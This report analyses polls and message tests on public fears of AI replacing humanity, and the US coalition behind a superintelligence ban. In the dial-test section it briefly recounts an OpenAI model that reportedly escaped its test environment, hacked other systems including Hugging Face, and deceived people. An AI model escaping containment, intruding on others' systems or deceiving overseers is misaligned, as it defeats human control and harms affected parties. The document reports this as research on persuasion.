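| Rejection of replacement | Future of Life Institute, February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | 80% chose a statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them"; 10% chose the other; 10% not sure |
| Rejection of replacement | Same poll | 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control; 4% disagreed; 14% not sure |
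| Rejection of replacement | AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | About 80% called government action to keep AI under human control extremely or very important |
| Opposition to superintelligence | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 23% thought trying to create it was a good idea |
| Opposition to superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
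| Opposition to superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | 69% would prohibit it until safe and publicly supported; 9% disagreed; 24% not sure |
| Fear of extinction | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Fear of extinction | Politico, September 2026, 2,064 adults, in The Blaze | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
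| Fear of extinction | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival |
| Fear of extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | 33% saw a high risk |
| Worry about jobs | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 70% expected fewer jobs; 30% of workers were concerned about their own |
| Worry about jobs | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs |

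### How wording changes the answers

In spring 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov asked Americans in three ways whether they supported a pause. Between 58 and 61 per cent supported it, and 19 to 23 per cent opposed it. That April the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 2,444 adults and found 51 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against, 20 per cent neutral and 4 per cent who didn't know.

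Rethink Priorities tried to make its question more neutral. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Rethink Priorities said that "some" had and that other technology leaders disagreed. Hearing that so many had signed may well have encouraged people to agree. But another of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition to the pause and still found 60 per cent support, so the counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two organisations also recruited different people.

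Answers about extinction varied much more with the wording of the question. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44 per cent said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities gave time limits, and estimated that 9 per cent of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 per cent within fifty. A campaigner could accurately report any of the three figures.

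Even similarly worded questions can give different results. Monmouth University found 55 per cent in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70 per cent. Some of that difference could be a real change of opinion, since the pause letter and much news coverage came in between. Similarly, the 51 per cent of 2023 and Politico's 48 per cent in 2026 don't show that support for a pause has fallen, because the questions were different.

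### Sponsors, priorities and unconsidered opinions

The Future of Life Institute commissioned its polls while campaigning for the policies they tested. In February 2026 it asked voters about the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, then published the results beside the declaration. It also wrote the opposing statements, and few people would find the claim that mandatory human oversight "slows progress" appealing. The institute did publish its full questions and answers, so readers can see these problems.

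Opponents of strict rules can also choose questions that favor their position. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote the foreword to the 2024 report by Dupont and colleagues. He hoped that public support would grow as people found that their worst fears had not come true. That report's question about China made caution sound risky, just as the institute's question made speed sound reckless. Each question describes a real trade-off but leaves out the one described in the other.

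Groups that compile polls also choose which results to include. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from an American consumer group that wants AI regulation, gathers results under headings such as a "6-1 margin" against letting the industry regulate itself. It cites a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72 per cent preferred slowing AI development. Such a memo can report every poll accurately and still omit Public First's finding that more people opposed a ban on new AI research (35 per cent) than wanted one immediately (22 per cent).

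People can also hold an opinion without caring much about it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4 per cent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. But a voter who tells a pollster they oppose superintelligence may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration.

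News events can temporarily raise the figures. Public First conducted Politico's poll from 13 to 15 September 2026, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone were in the news. Respondents had probably heard more about extinction than usual.

Many people also make up an answer on the spot, which Rethink Priorities calls a "pseudo-opinion". The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 suggests how often this happens. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", while 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it. The two figures add up to 124, so at least 24 per cent must have called both outcomes likely. A few may have had a consistent picture in mind, such as a fast but unintelligent machine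 that nobody can switch off, but most were probably reacting to each statement separately.

### Party, age, religion and country

Democrats are generally more worried about AI than Republicans, but the gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Fifty-eight per cent of the left and 44 per cent of the right supported pausing AI. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. CBS News, however, reported that views did not closely follow party or age.

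Majorities in both parties give the same answers about human control of AI. In the institute's February poll, 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Donald Trump's chose the statement that AI should serve people. In the ABC poll, 68 per cent of Democrats, 63 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

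These party differences are recent and may not last. An older survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported in *General attitudes toward AI*, found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI. By 2026, a Fox News poll found that 61 per cent of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably and 53 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably.

Young people have become more pessimistic about AI than older people, although they use it more. Quinnipiac found in March that 81 per cent of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57 per cent of people born before 1946. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. In 2023, by contrast, Rethink Priorities found that the oldest group was most supportive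 of a pause, though younger people were already more likely to think AI might cause extinction.

The evidence on religion is thin. GovAI's older survey found that Americans with no religious affiliation were more supportive of developing AI than Christians were. A Fox News poll found that 52 per cent of Catholics were favourable to AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. Neither result shows what believers think about AI replacing humanity, since a Catholic who likes chatbots could still have strong religious objections to that.

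Most of these polls cover only the United States. Public First also polled Britain in 2024 and got nearly the same answers about superintelligence as in the United States: 21 per cent thought trying to create it was a good idea, and 40 per cent had not known that laboratories were trying. Opinion in two rich English-speaking countries is a poor guide to opinion in China or India, so these polls cannot confirm Émile Torres's claim about what nearly everyone in the world thinks of an AI takeover.

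### The few who would not mind

In several polls, a small minority gave answers that a successionist might also give, but none of the questions was enough to identify successionists. The 5 per cent who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible may have hoped it would cure cancer, and the 15 per cent who would accept an AI supervisor may have been unhappy with human managers.

The respondents most likely to accept being replaced by AI are the roughly 4 per cent who disagreed that humanity must remain in control of it. Even that figure is doubtful, because careless answers can easily produce a few per cent. Later in the same questionnaire, 8 per cent strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through AI, which hardly anyone can have meant. By then people had answered more than thirty questions, and some had probably stopped reading closely or misread the "not".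 The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but this evidently did not remove every mistaken answer.

The poll could also miss successionists. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Daniel Faggella would have humanity give way only to a worthy successor, so both could agree that people should control AI for now. Some of the 14 per cent who were not sure might accept a gentle succession if somebody described one.

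A direct question to the public would need to cover one outcome at a time, as would the survey that AI researchers have yet to be given. For example, it could ask people to imagine that humans dwindled away over several centuries, without violence, and conscious AIs carried on their civilisation. Respondents could say whether this would be good, acceptable or bad, or choose "don't know". A second version could have people living on in comfort while AI made the decisions. Pollsters would also need to include an absurd statement to estimate how many apparent supporters of replacement had just ticked the wrong box. Putting the same questions to AI company staff would show whether their views really differ from the public's.

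## Does saying "they want to replace you" change minds?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether quoting successionists changes anyone's opinion, including academics, party pollsters and the groups that study public opinion on AI or try to influence it (the AI Policy Institute, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, the Seismic Foundation, Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory). Campaigns often keep this kind of research private, however. The nearest evidence, from tests of other warnings about AI, suggests that a warning can shift opinion by several points for a short time, and that people find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction.

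### How a message test works

In a message test, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different message and then ask everyone the same questions. A control group sees no message or reads about something unrelated. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average in age, party and existing opinions, so if their answers differ, the messages are the likely reason.

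If 60 per cent of the people who read a message support a pause in AI development, and 59 per cent of the control group do too, the message has raised support by only about one point. This difference is a net figure, so a gain of five points could mean that eight people in a hundred moved towards the campaigner's position and three moved away from it.

People may like a message because they already agree with it, so a popular message may persuade nobody. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 80 per cent of voters preferred the statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them", but it had no control group, so it cannot show whether reading those words changed anyone's mind. The poll had also presented parts of the statement, such as human control and company liability, in five earlier questions. Even if the wording was persuasive, only about a fifth of voters were left to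 persuade.

People can also call an argument good without acting on it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of Americans, majorities rated the benefits of advanced AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to.

Poll answers can change even when nobody has been persuaded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked 1,007 likely voters about banning local data centres. Support for the ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements. Because the alternative can change the answer even when the ban is worded identically, a message test has to ask every group the same question.

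Asking people whether a message persuaded them is less reliable than comparing them with a control group. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Some had surely changed their minds, but others may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted or misremembered their earlier views.

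### Extinction, jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, has compared warnings about extinction with other messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which the least.

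Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, with little difference between the three messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better with 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This method forces people to choose, so it is good at ranking messages, but it can't show how many of the 18, if any, would change minds. Jobs may also have scored well because Americans were already worried about prices and work. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

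Results are mixed in controlled experiments on warnings that AI will take jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that AI capable of automating work from nursing to software engineering could arrive as early as 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do.

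Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found a larger effect. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, having published their study plan in advance. Some people read a statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group of 3,304 read nothing. A pessimistic version said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. An optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, and a balanced version combined the two.

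In the control group, 64 per cent said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its groups were large and the results were similar in all three countries.

Campaigners would probably get a smaller effect from a social media post. Everyone who read a statement in this experiment had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and could reread it. People scrolling through a feed would read less carefully.

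Changing opinions did not lead to more activism. Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of petitions on Change.org, and 45 per cent of the control group said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change that share, and the other two lowered it by about three points. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample actually signed. Readers of the pessimistic statement also showed no clear preference for particular protections. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, so some of the effect may have come just from thinking about the subject.

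### Do people believe technology leaders?

Campaigners who quote Page or Sutton expect the speaker's position to make the remark more alarming. The closest test of that idea, reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), used warnings from technology leaders. Conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script.

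In the first round, in July, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says that dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

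This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Focus groups are small, there was no control group, and the second round had different participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The Hugging Face story probably helped, but the results can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

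The warnings in the Altman script could sound like advertising for his own product, but a successionist scientist gains little by saying he would accept human extinction. The scientist's remark only expresses a view, though, while the Hugging Face script described something AI had done.

### Naming a villain

"They want to replace you" names an enemy, and Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, has found some evidence that naming one helps. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos and concludes that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The report shows the size of the effect only on a chart.

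Its sample script blames "mega-corporations" and billionaires, promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing to workers whom AI displaces, and claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. It ends by saying of the other side, "They work for the bots. We work for you." ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, says the 75 per cent figure has no credible basis and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation".

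ITIF has a good point, and it applies to quotations too. A message test measures whether people change their answers, so a false claim can score higher than a true one. If campaigners tested Futurism's headline about AI leaders "secretly hoping" for extinction against an accurate summary of the same article, the headline might well change more answers.

The villain may not have been what made the videos effective. The sample script also contains a frightening statistic and an expensive promise, and viewers could have responded to any of the three. Argyle et al. (2025) note that researchers often struggle to isolate a single part of a persuasive message. The videos' effect on support for Democrats also doesn't show whether they changed anyone's opinion of AI.

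Two other studies suggest that criticism works better when combined with something else. In Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), the best of 21 messages linked what people were paying for petrol to Donald Trump's leadership. In an experiment reported in Grow Progress' *Contrast, Don't Just Criticize*, messages that contrasted two sides won more support for Democrats than criticism alone. Grow Progress sells message testing, and neither study was about AI. Still, a quotation from Sutton on its own gives people someone to oppose but leaves out what they stand to lose this year and what the campaigner would do instead.

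In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, 42 per cent of respondents thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. A quotation that confirms this suspicion might be more persuasive than a warning about extinction, because people would have to distrust a company rather than imagine the end of the world. But it might change very few opinions, since the views of people who already distrust the companies have less room to change.

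### Appealing to the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position using values the audience already holds, instead of the values that led the speaker to it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* mentions it among the tactics that Stanford researchers have studied. In one experiment, the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer found that American conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection when an article described pollution as contamination instead of harm.

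The focus groups are slight evidence that something similar could work for AI. "AI is making people dumber" failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, and a little better with liberals than with conservatives. It describes an offence against human dignity, which many people also dislike about successionism. But people can dislike a chatbot that pretends to be a friend without opposing the builders of superintelligence, and Engagious did not test whether one leads to the other.

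### How long an effect lasts

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again a couple of months later. The groups no longer differed in their demand for government action. The researchers cite earlier work showing that the effects of priming, which brings a subject to the front of people's minds, fade faster than those of new information. They also point out that Trump was elected and the German government collapsed between the two rounds.

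The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting effect of a few points. If the four groups remained in about the same proportions, each had roughly 750 people, which would have given the researchers only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original 6.7 points. Most of the effect had probably gone, but some of it may have remained.

Longer exchanges may have more lasting effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Bailey and Torres call the effects of such conversations durable. This shift doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of people changed sides, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.7 points. People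 can also raise objections in a conversation and get answers, which a leaflet doesn't allow.

People might remember a successionist quotation longer than a general warning because it contains a fact that is new to most of them. Someone may forget a gloomy paragraph about jobs but remember that a famous scientist said human extinction could be "OK". Remembering this would not guarantee that it still affected their opinion of a law.

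### How the message could fail

People may not believe that AI could replace humanity. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why some Americans reject the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who explained their disagreement, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent said that people would keep AI under control. A larger share than either thought that other problems mattered more. A quotation can prove to people who doubt the danger that successionists exist, but they could reply that what successionists want is impossible.

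The message could also encourage fatalism. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of these voters may believe extinction is a long way off, and others may think they can do nothing about it. Quoting Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable could further discourage those who feel powerless. Engagious found that people supported specific measures, such as a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so naming a measure alongside the quotation might help.

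Quoting these remarks could make campaigners seem extreme. Many people have never heard anyone say that AI should replace humanity, and might think a leaflet quoting that view is spreading a conspiracy theory. The slogan "they want to replace you" makes this more likely, because it resembles the language of the "great replacement", a racist conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. An accurate quotation with a name and a date would be harder to misunderstand than the slogan. But someone who looked up the remark and found that few people agreed with it might distrust the campaigner's other claims.

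Quoting successionists may also make AI look more powerful. They assume that machines could inherit the world, which is roughly what a company might want investors to believe. A listener might conclude that the United States must build such machines before China does. In the focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries gaining control of advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so fear of China does not always lead to support for a race. No published test seems to show whether a quotation would move them toward a race or an agreement. Some AI executives reportedly fear that talk of handover is causing a public backlash, but their fear is not evidence that such talk changes minds.

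Finally, many people probably take being replaced by AI to mean losing a job, so the message could win support for retraining or a tax on AI companies without changing opinions of superintelligence. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement raised by 12.1 percentage points the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their view. This is as expected, because the statement was about jobs, but a campaigner who used an ambiguous slogan might get the same result and mistake it for support for a treaty.

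### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this with four groups, each reading a passage of about the same length:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | Sutton's answer when David Price asked him about AIs wiping out humanity, including his condition and a line saying who he is |
| Paraphrase with prevalence | "Some AI researchers think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Nobody has counted them, but one researcher guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of AI developers would be comfortable with causing human extinction." |
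| Job loss | A warning that AI could replace many workers, without an invented statistic |
| Control | A passage about something unrelated, such as a national park |

Sutton is a better choice than Page because he made his remark on the record. The main question afterwards should be one that divides people, such as whether to pause AI development. Almost everyone already supports an off switch, so a question about that would leave few people to persuade.

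The researchers would also need enough people in each group. Suppose 50 per cent of the control group support a pause and the researchers want to detect a rise to 54 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance (known as 80 per cent power) of detecting a real one. These two choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. With p₁ and p₂ standing for support in the two groups, the number of people needed per group is:

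n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The first term is about 7.85, the second is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.4984, and the last is 0.04² = 0.0016. This gives about 2,450 people per group, or 9,800 in all. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people split in half could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

Comparing the messages with one another is harder because the differences are likely to be smaller. If the quotation's effect were two points larger than the paraphrase's, the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each of those groups to detect the difference. They also could not be sure what caused it, since the passages differ both in wording and in whether they state how common the view is. Adding a fifth group that reads the paraphrase without the figures on how common the view is would separate the two explanations.

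A second survey two months later would show whether the effect lasted. If only about a quarter of participants returned, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the researchers would need to start with more than 9,000 per group to end with 2,450. They could save money by following up only the control group and the group that saw the most effective message.

The questionnaire should also ask whether people trust AI companies to regulate themselves, how powerful they expect AI to become, and what share of AI developers they think would accept humanity's replacement. The last question would help test whether the quotation persuades fairly. If the quotation was more persuasive than the paraphrase mainly among people who came away believing that most AI developers are successionists, its advantage probably came from a false impression.

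## Can a pro-human appeal unite left and right?

People on the American left and right have signed the same demands about AI, including a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it, but for different reasons. Unions worry mainly about jobs, and several politicians about corporate power or children. Only a few coalition partners worry most about AI replacing humanity. Congress has not enacted the ban, and the coalition's clearest results so far are in Florida.

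### The joint statements

The Future of Life Institute organised both of the main statements. It published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Hundreds of public figures signed at the start, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described the statement in its newsletter.

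They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief White House strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pope's adviser on AI. The institute's website now dates the announcement to the following March.

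Some signatories gave their reasons in the announcement. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that people could neither understand nor control. Prince Harry said that AI should serve humanity, "not replace it". Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop junkies", harms that existing chatbots could cause without being superintelligent. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" because it only required adequate safety measures. That reading makes it easier for people who want superintelligence eventually to sign.

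The institute then tried to agree on a longer list. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The group included conservative academics and union representatives, and nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to a report in The Verge reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that took part (*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026). Max Tegmark, co-founder of the institute that held the meeting, had invited the participants who spoke to The Verge, according to AIChief. Randi Weingarten, a leader of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped to draft the text. She found that the institute's ideas resembled her union's rules for AI in schools.

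The institute released the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on 4 March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The ban on superintelligence is one of its 33 principles. Others would require off-switches, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests of chatbots before release, including tests of whether they increase suicidal thoughts. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties.

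The Declaration slightly changed the Statement's condition for lifting the ban. The Statement requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, while the Declaration requires them to agree only that it *can* be. A scientist might think safe superintelligence possible but doubt that the companies racing to build it would take the necessary care. Such a scientist could help to lift the ban only under the Declaration. Neither text explains who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support.

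Two newer groups use similar language. Humans in Control, which began in January 2026, said in its announcement on the web forum LessWrong that AI should "help people, not replace them". It wants to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 election. Humans First, which launched a month later, holds town halls and protests.

| Text or group | Demand about superintelligence | Other demands |
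|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and the public strongly supports it | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | 32 other principles, on human control, monopolies, children, privacy and liability |
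| Humans in Control, since January 2026 | A verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | Companies and governments should be responsible for harm |
| Humans First, since February 2026 | Not a main demand at its New York town hall | Politicians should refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors; states should pass AI laws |

### How much of this is about succession?

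The Declaration's preamble mentions successionists once: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." This meets two of the tests for a fair quotation, because the preamble acknowledges that the view is rare and claims only that its holders have influence. But it names nobody, so readers cannot check the claim. The word "altering" also groups people who want to improve human bodies with people who want machines to replace humanity.

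Elsewhere in the preamble, the "race to replace" means AI replacing people as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and later in most jobs and decisions. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, used the phrase in the same broad way in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the Declaration. He called the movement "an immune response" to the race, then spoke of harm to children, lost jobs and billionaires with extraordinary power.

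The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, explained its own position in a supplementary statement, supporting "the spirit" of the principles and adding that work is an essential part of human dignity. It asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It did not mention superintelligence or anyone who wants humanity to disappear.

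The Future of Life Institute presents this variety as a strength. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper said all four had endorsed the Declaration, although the launch announcement names only the first three. The Inquirer also noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

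### What each partner objects to

#### Josh Hawley

The Republican senator Josh Hawley talks about transhumanism more than any of the campaigners' other elected partners. He told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to his Senate office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). In the full speech, he argued that transhumanists want to overcome common human limits, and that replacing "the common" means "replacing common people". He said farmers and construction workers would have no place in a silicon utopia because they make their living with their bodies.

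Hawley fears that an enhanced elite will rule everyone else, which is different from the replacement that successionists discuss. The step from common limits to common people is also weak, because a treatment that spares a builder from back pain removes a common weakness and leaves the builder better off. Hawley's main evidence for what technologists believe was the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1957. Hawley said that "untold numbers" of today's technologists agree with Huxley, but he quoted none who said so.

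Republican senator Josh Hawley's proposals would make sense even if no transhumanists existed. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for people, so that only humans could drive lorries, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, people to own their data, and the government to inspect the most advanced systems. He called protecting children "our lodestar". In June 2026 he told the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). His main complaint is about corporate power, especially over jobs.

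Some on the right think Hawley has chosen the wrong enemy. A writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and said conservatives exaggerated its importance. Hawley had partly anticipated this objection by saying that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But that argument makes his discussion of the builders' beliefs unnecessary.

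#### Steve Bannon and Joe Allen

Joe Allen comes closest to making the replacement of humanity his main issue. He spent five years as a correspondent on Bannon's War Room podcast, where he talked about transhumanism, then left to help start Humans First. Spitfire News describes transhumanism as the idea that people are merging with machines through AI, robots and smartphones. Allen objects to merger at least as much as to separate machine successors, so he would probably also reject the future Richard Sutton calls "augmented humans".

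Bannon gave Allen access to his audience and signed both joint statements. According to *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026), he and Sanders have both endorsed plans to partly nationalise AI companies. Public ownership would take power from the companies, but a government could still build a successor to humanity. On this evidence, Bannon's practical complaint is about who owns the technology.

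#### Bernie Sanders and the unions

At a meeting in April 2026, Sanders and the leaders of many large unions denounced "AI oligarchs" and called for workers to direct how companies introduce AI. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that union leaders portrayed the industry's bosses as eager to replace humans. Here "replace" means replacing employees to increase profits, so the main complaint is about jobs, and the leaders blame corporate power. Sanders also worries about more than jobs. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, and Conti notes that he has warned about people losing control of their destiny.

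#### Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, which the Vatican published in May 2026 as *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that people must protect a humanity that "no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour" (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). This is a claim about human worth, so in the Pope's sense a machine could do all of a person's work, and even outlive the species, without replacing humanity.

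The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* says that the encyclical continues recent Catholic warnings about transhumanism and posthumanism. It also quotes the Pope's call to "disarm" AI, by which he means preventing it from dominating humanity and "freeing technology from monopolistic control". His deepest complaint is therefore that AI may lead people to treat one another as less than human, while monopoly is one of his main practical targets. His AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but this does not commit the Church to a ban.

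#### Wes Moore

In November 2026 Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. He referred to the first chapter of Genesis and said that God gave dominion over the earth "to humanity, not to robots". The interview appears in Curi (2026), *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money*.

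Moore attributed the lack of regulation to money. He said that members of Congress trade shares while promising to protect the public, and that billionaires make decisions "in a quiet room by themselves". The policy framework he published in September would hold companies responsible for dangerous models, protect workers from surveillance and protect children. In Axios' accounts of the interview, he does not accuse anyone of wanting AI to succeed humanity. Rival AI companies were then arguing about whether people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, but his main complaint was the political influence of a few rich companies.

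| Partner | Main complaint | What "replacement" means to them |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Corporate power, especially over jobs | An elite displacing ordinary people |
| Bannon | Corporate power, on limited evidence | Covered on his show as merger with machines |
| Allen | Replacement of humanity | Merger with machines |
| Sanders and the unions | Jobs | Owners displacing workers |
| Leo XIV | Loss of human dignity, with monopoly as a target | Something no machine could achieve |
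| Wes Moore | Corporate power and corruption | Machines taking control that belongs to people |

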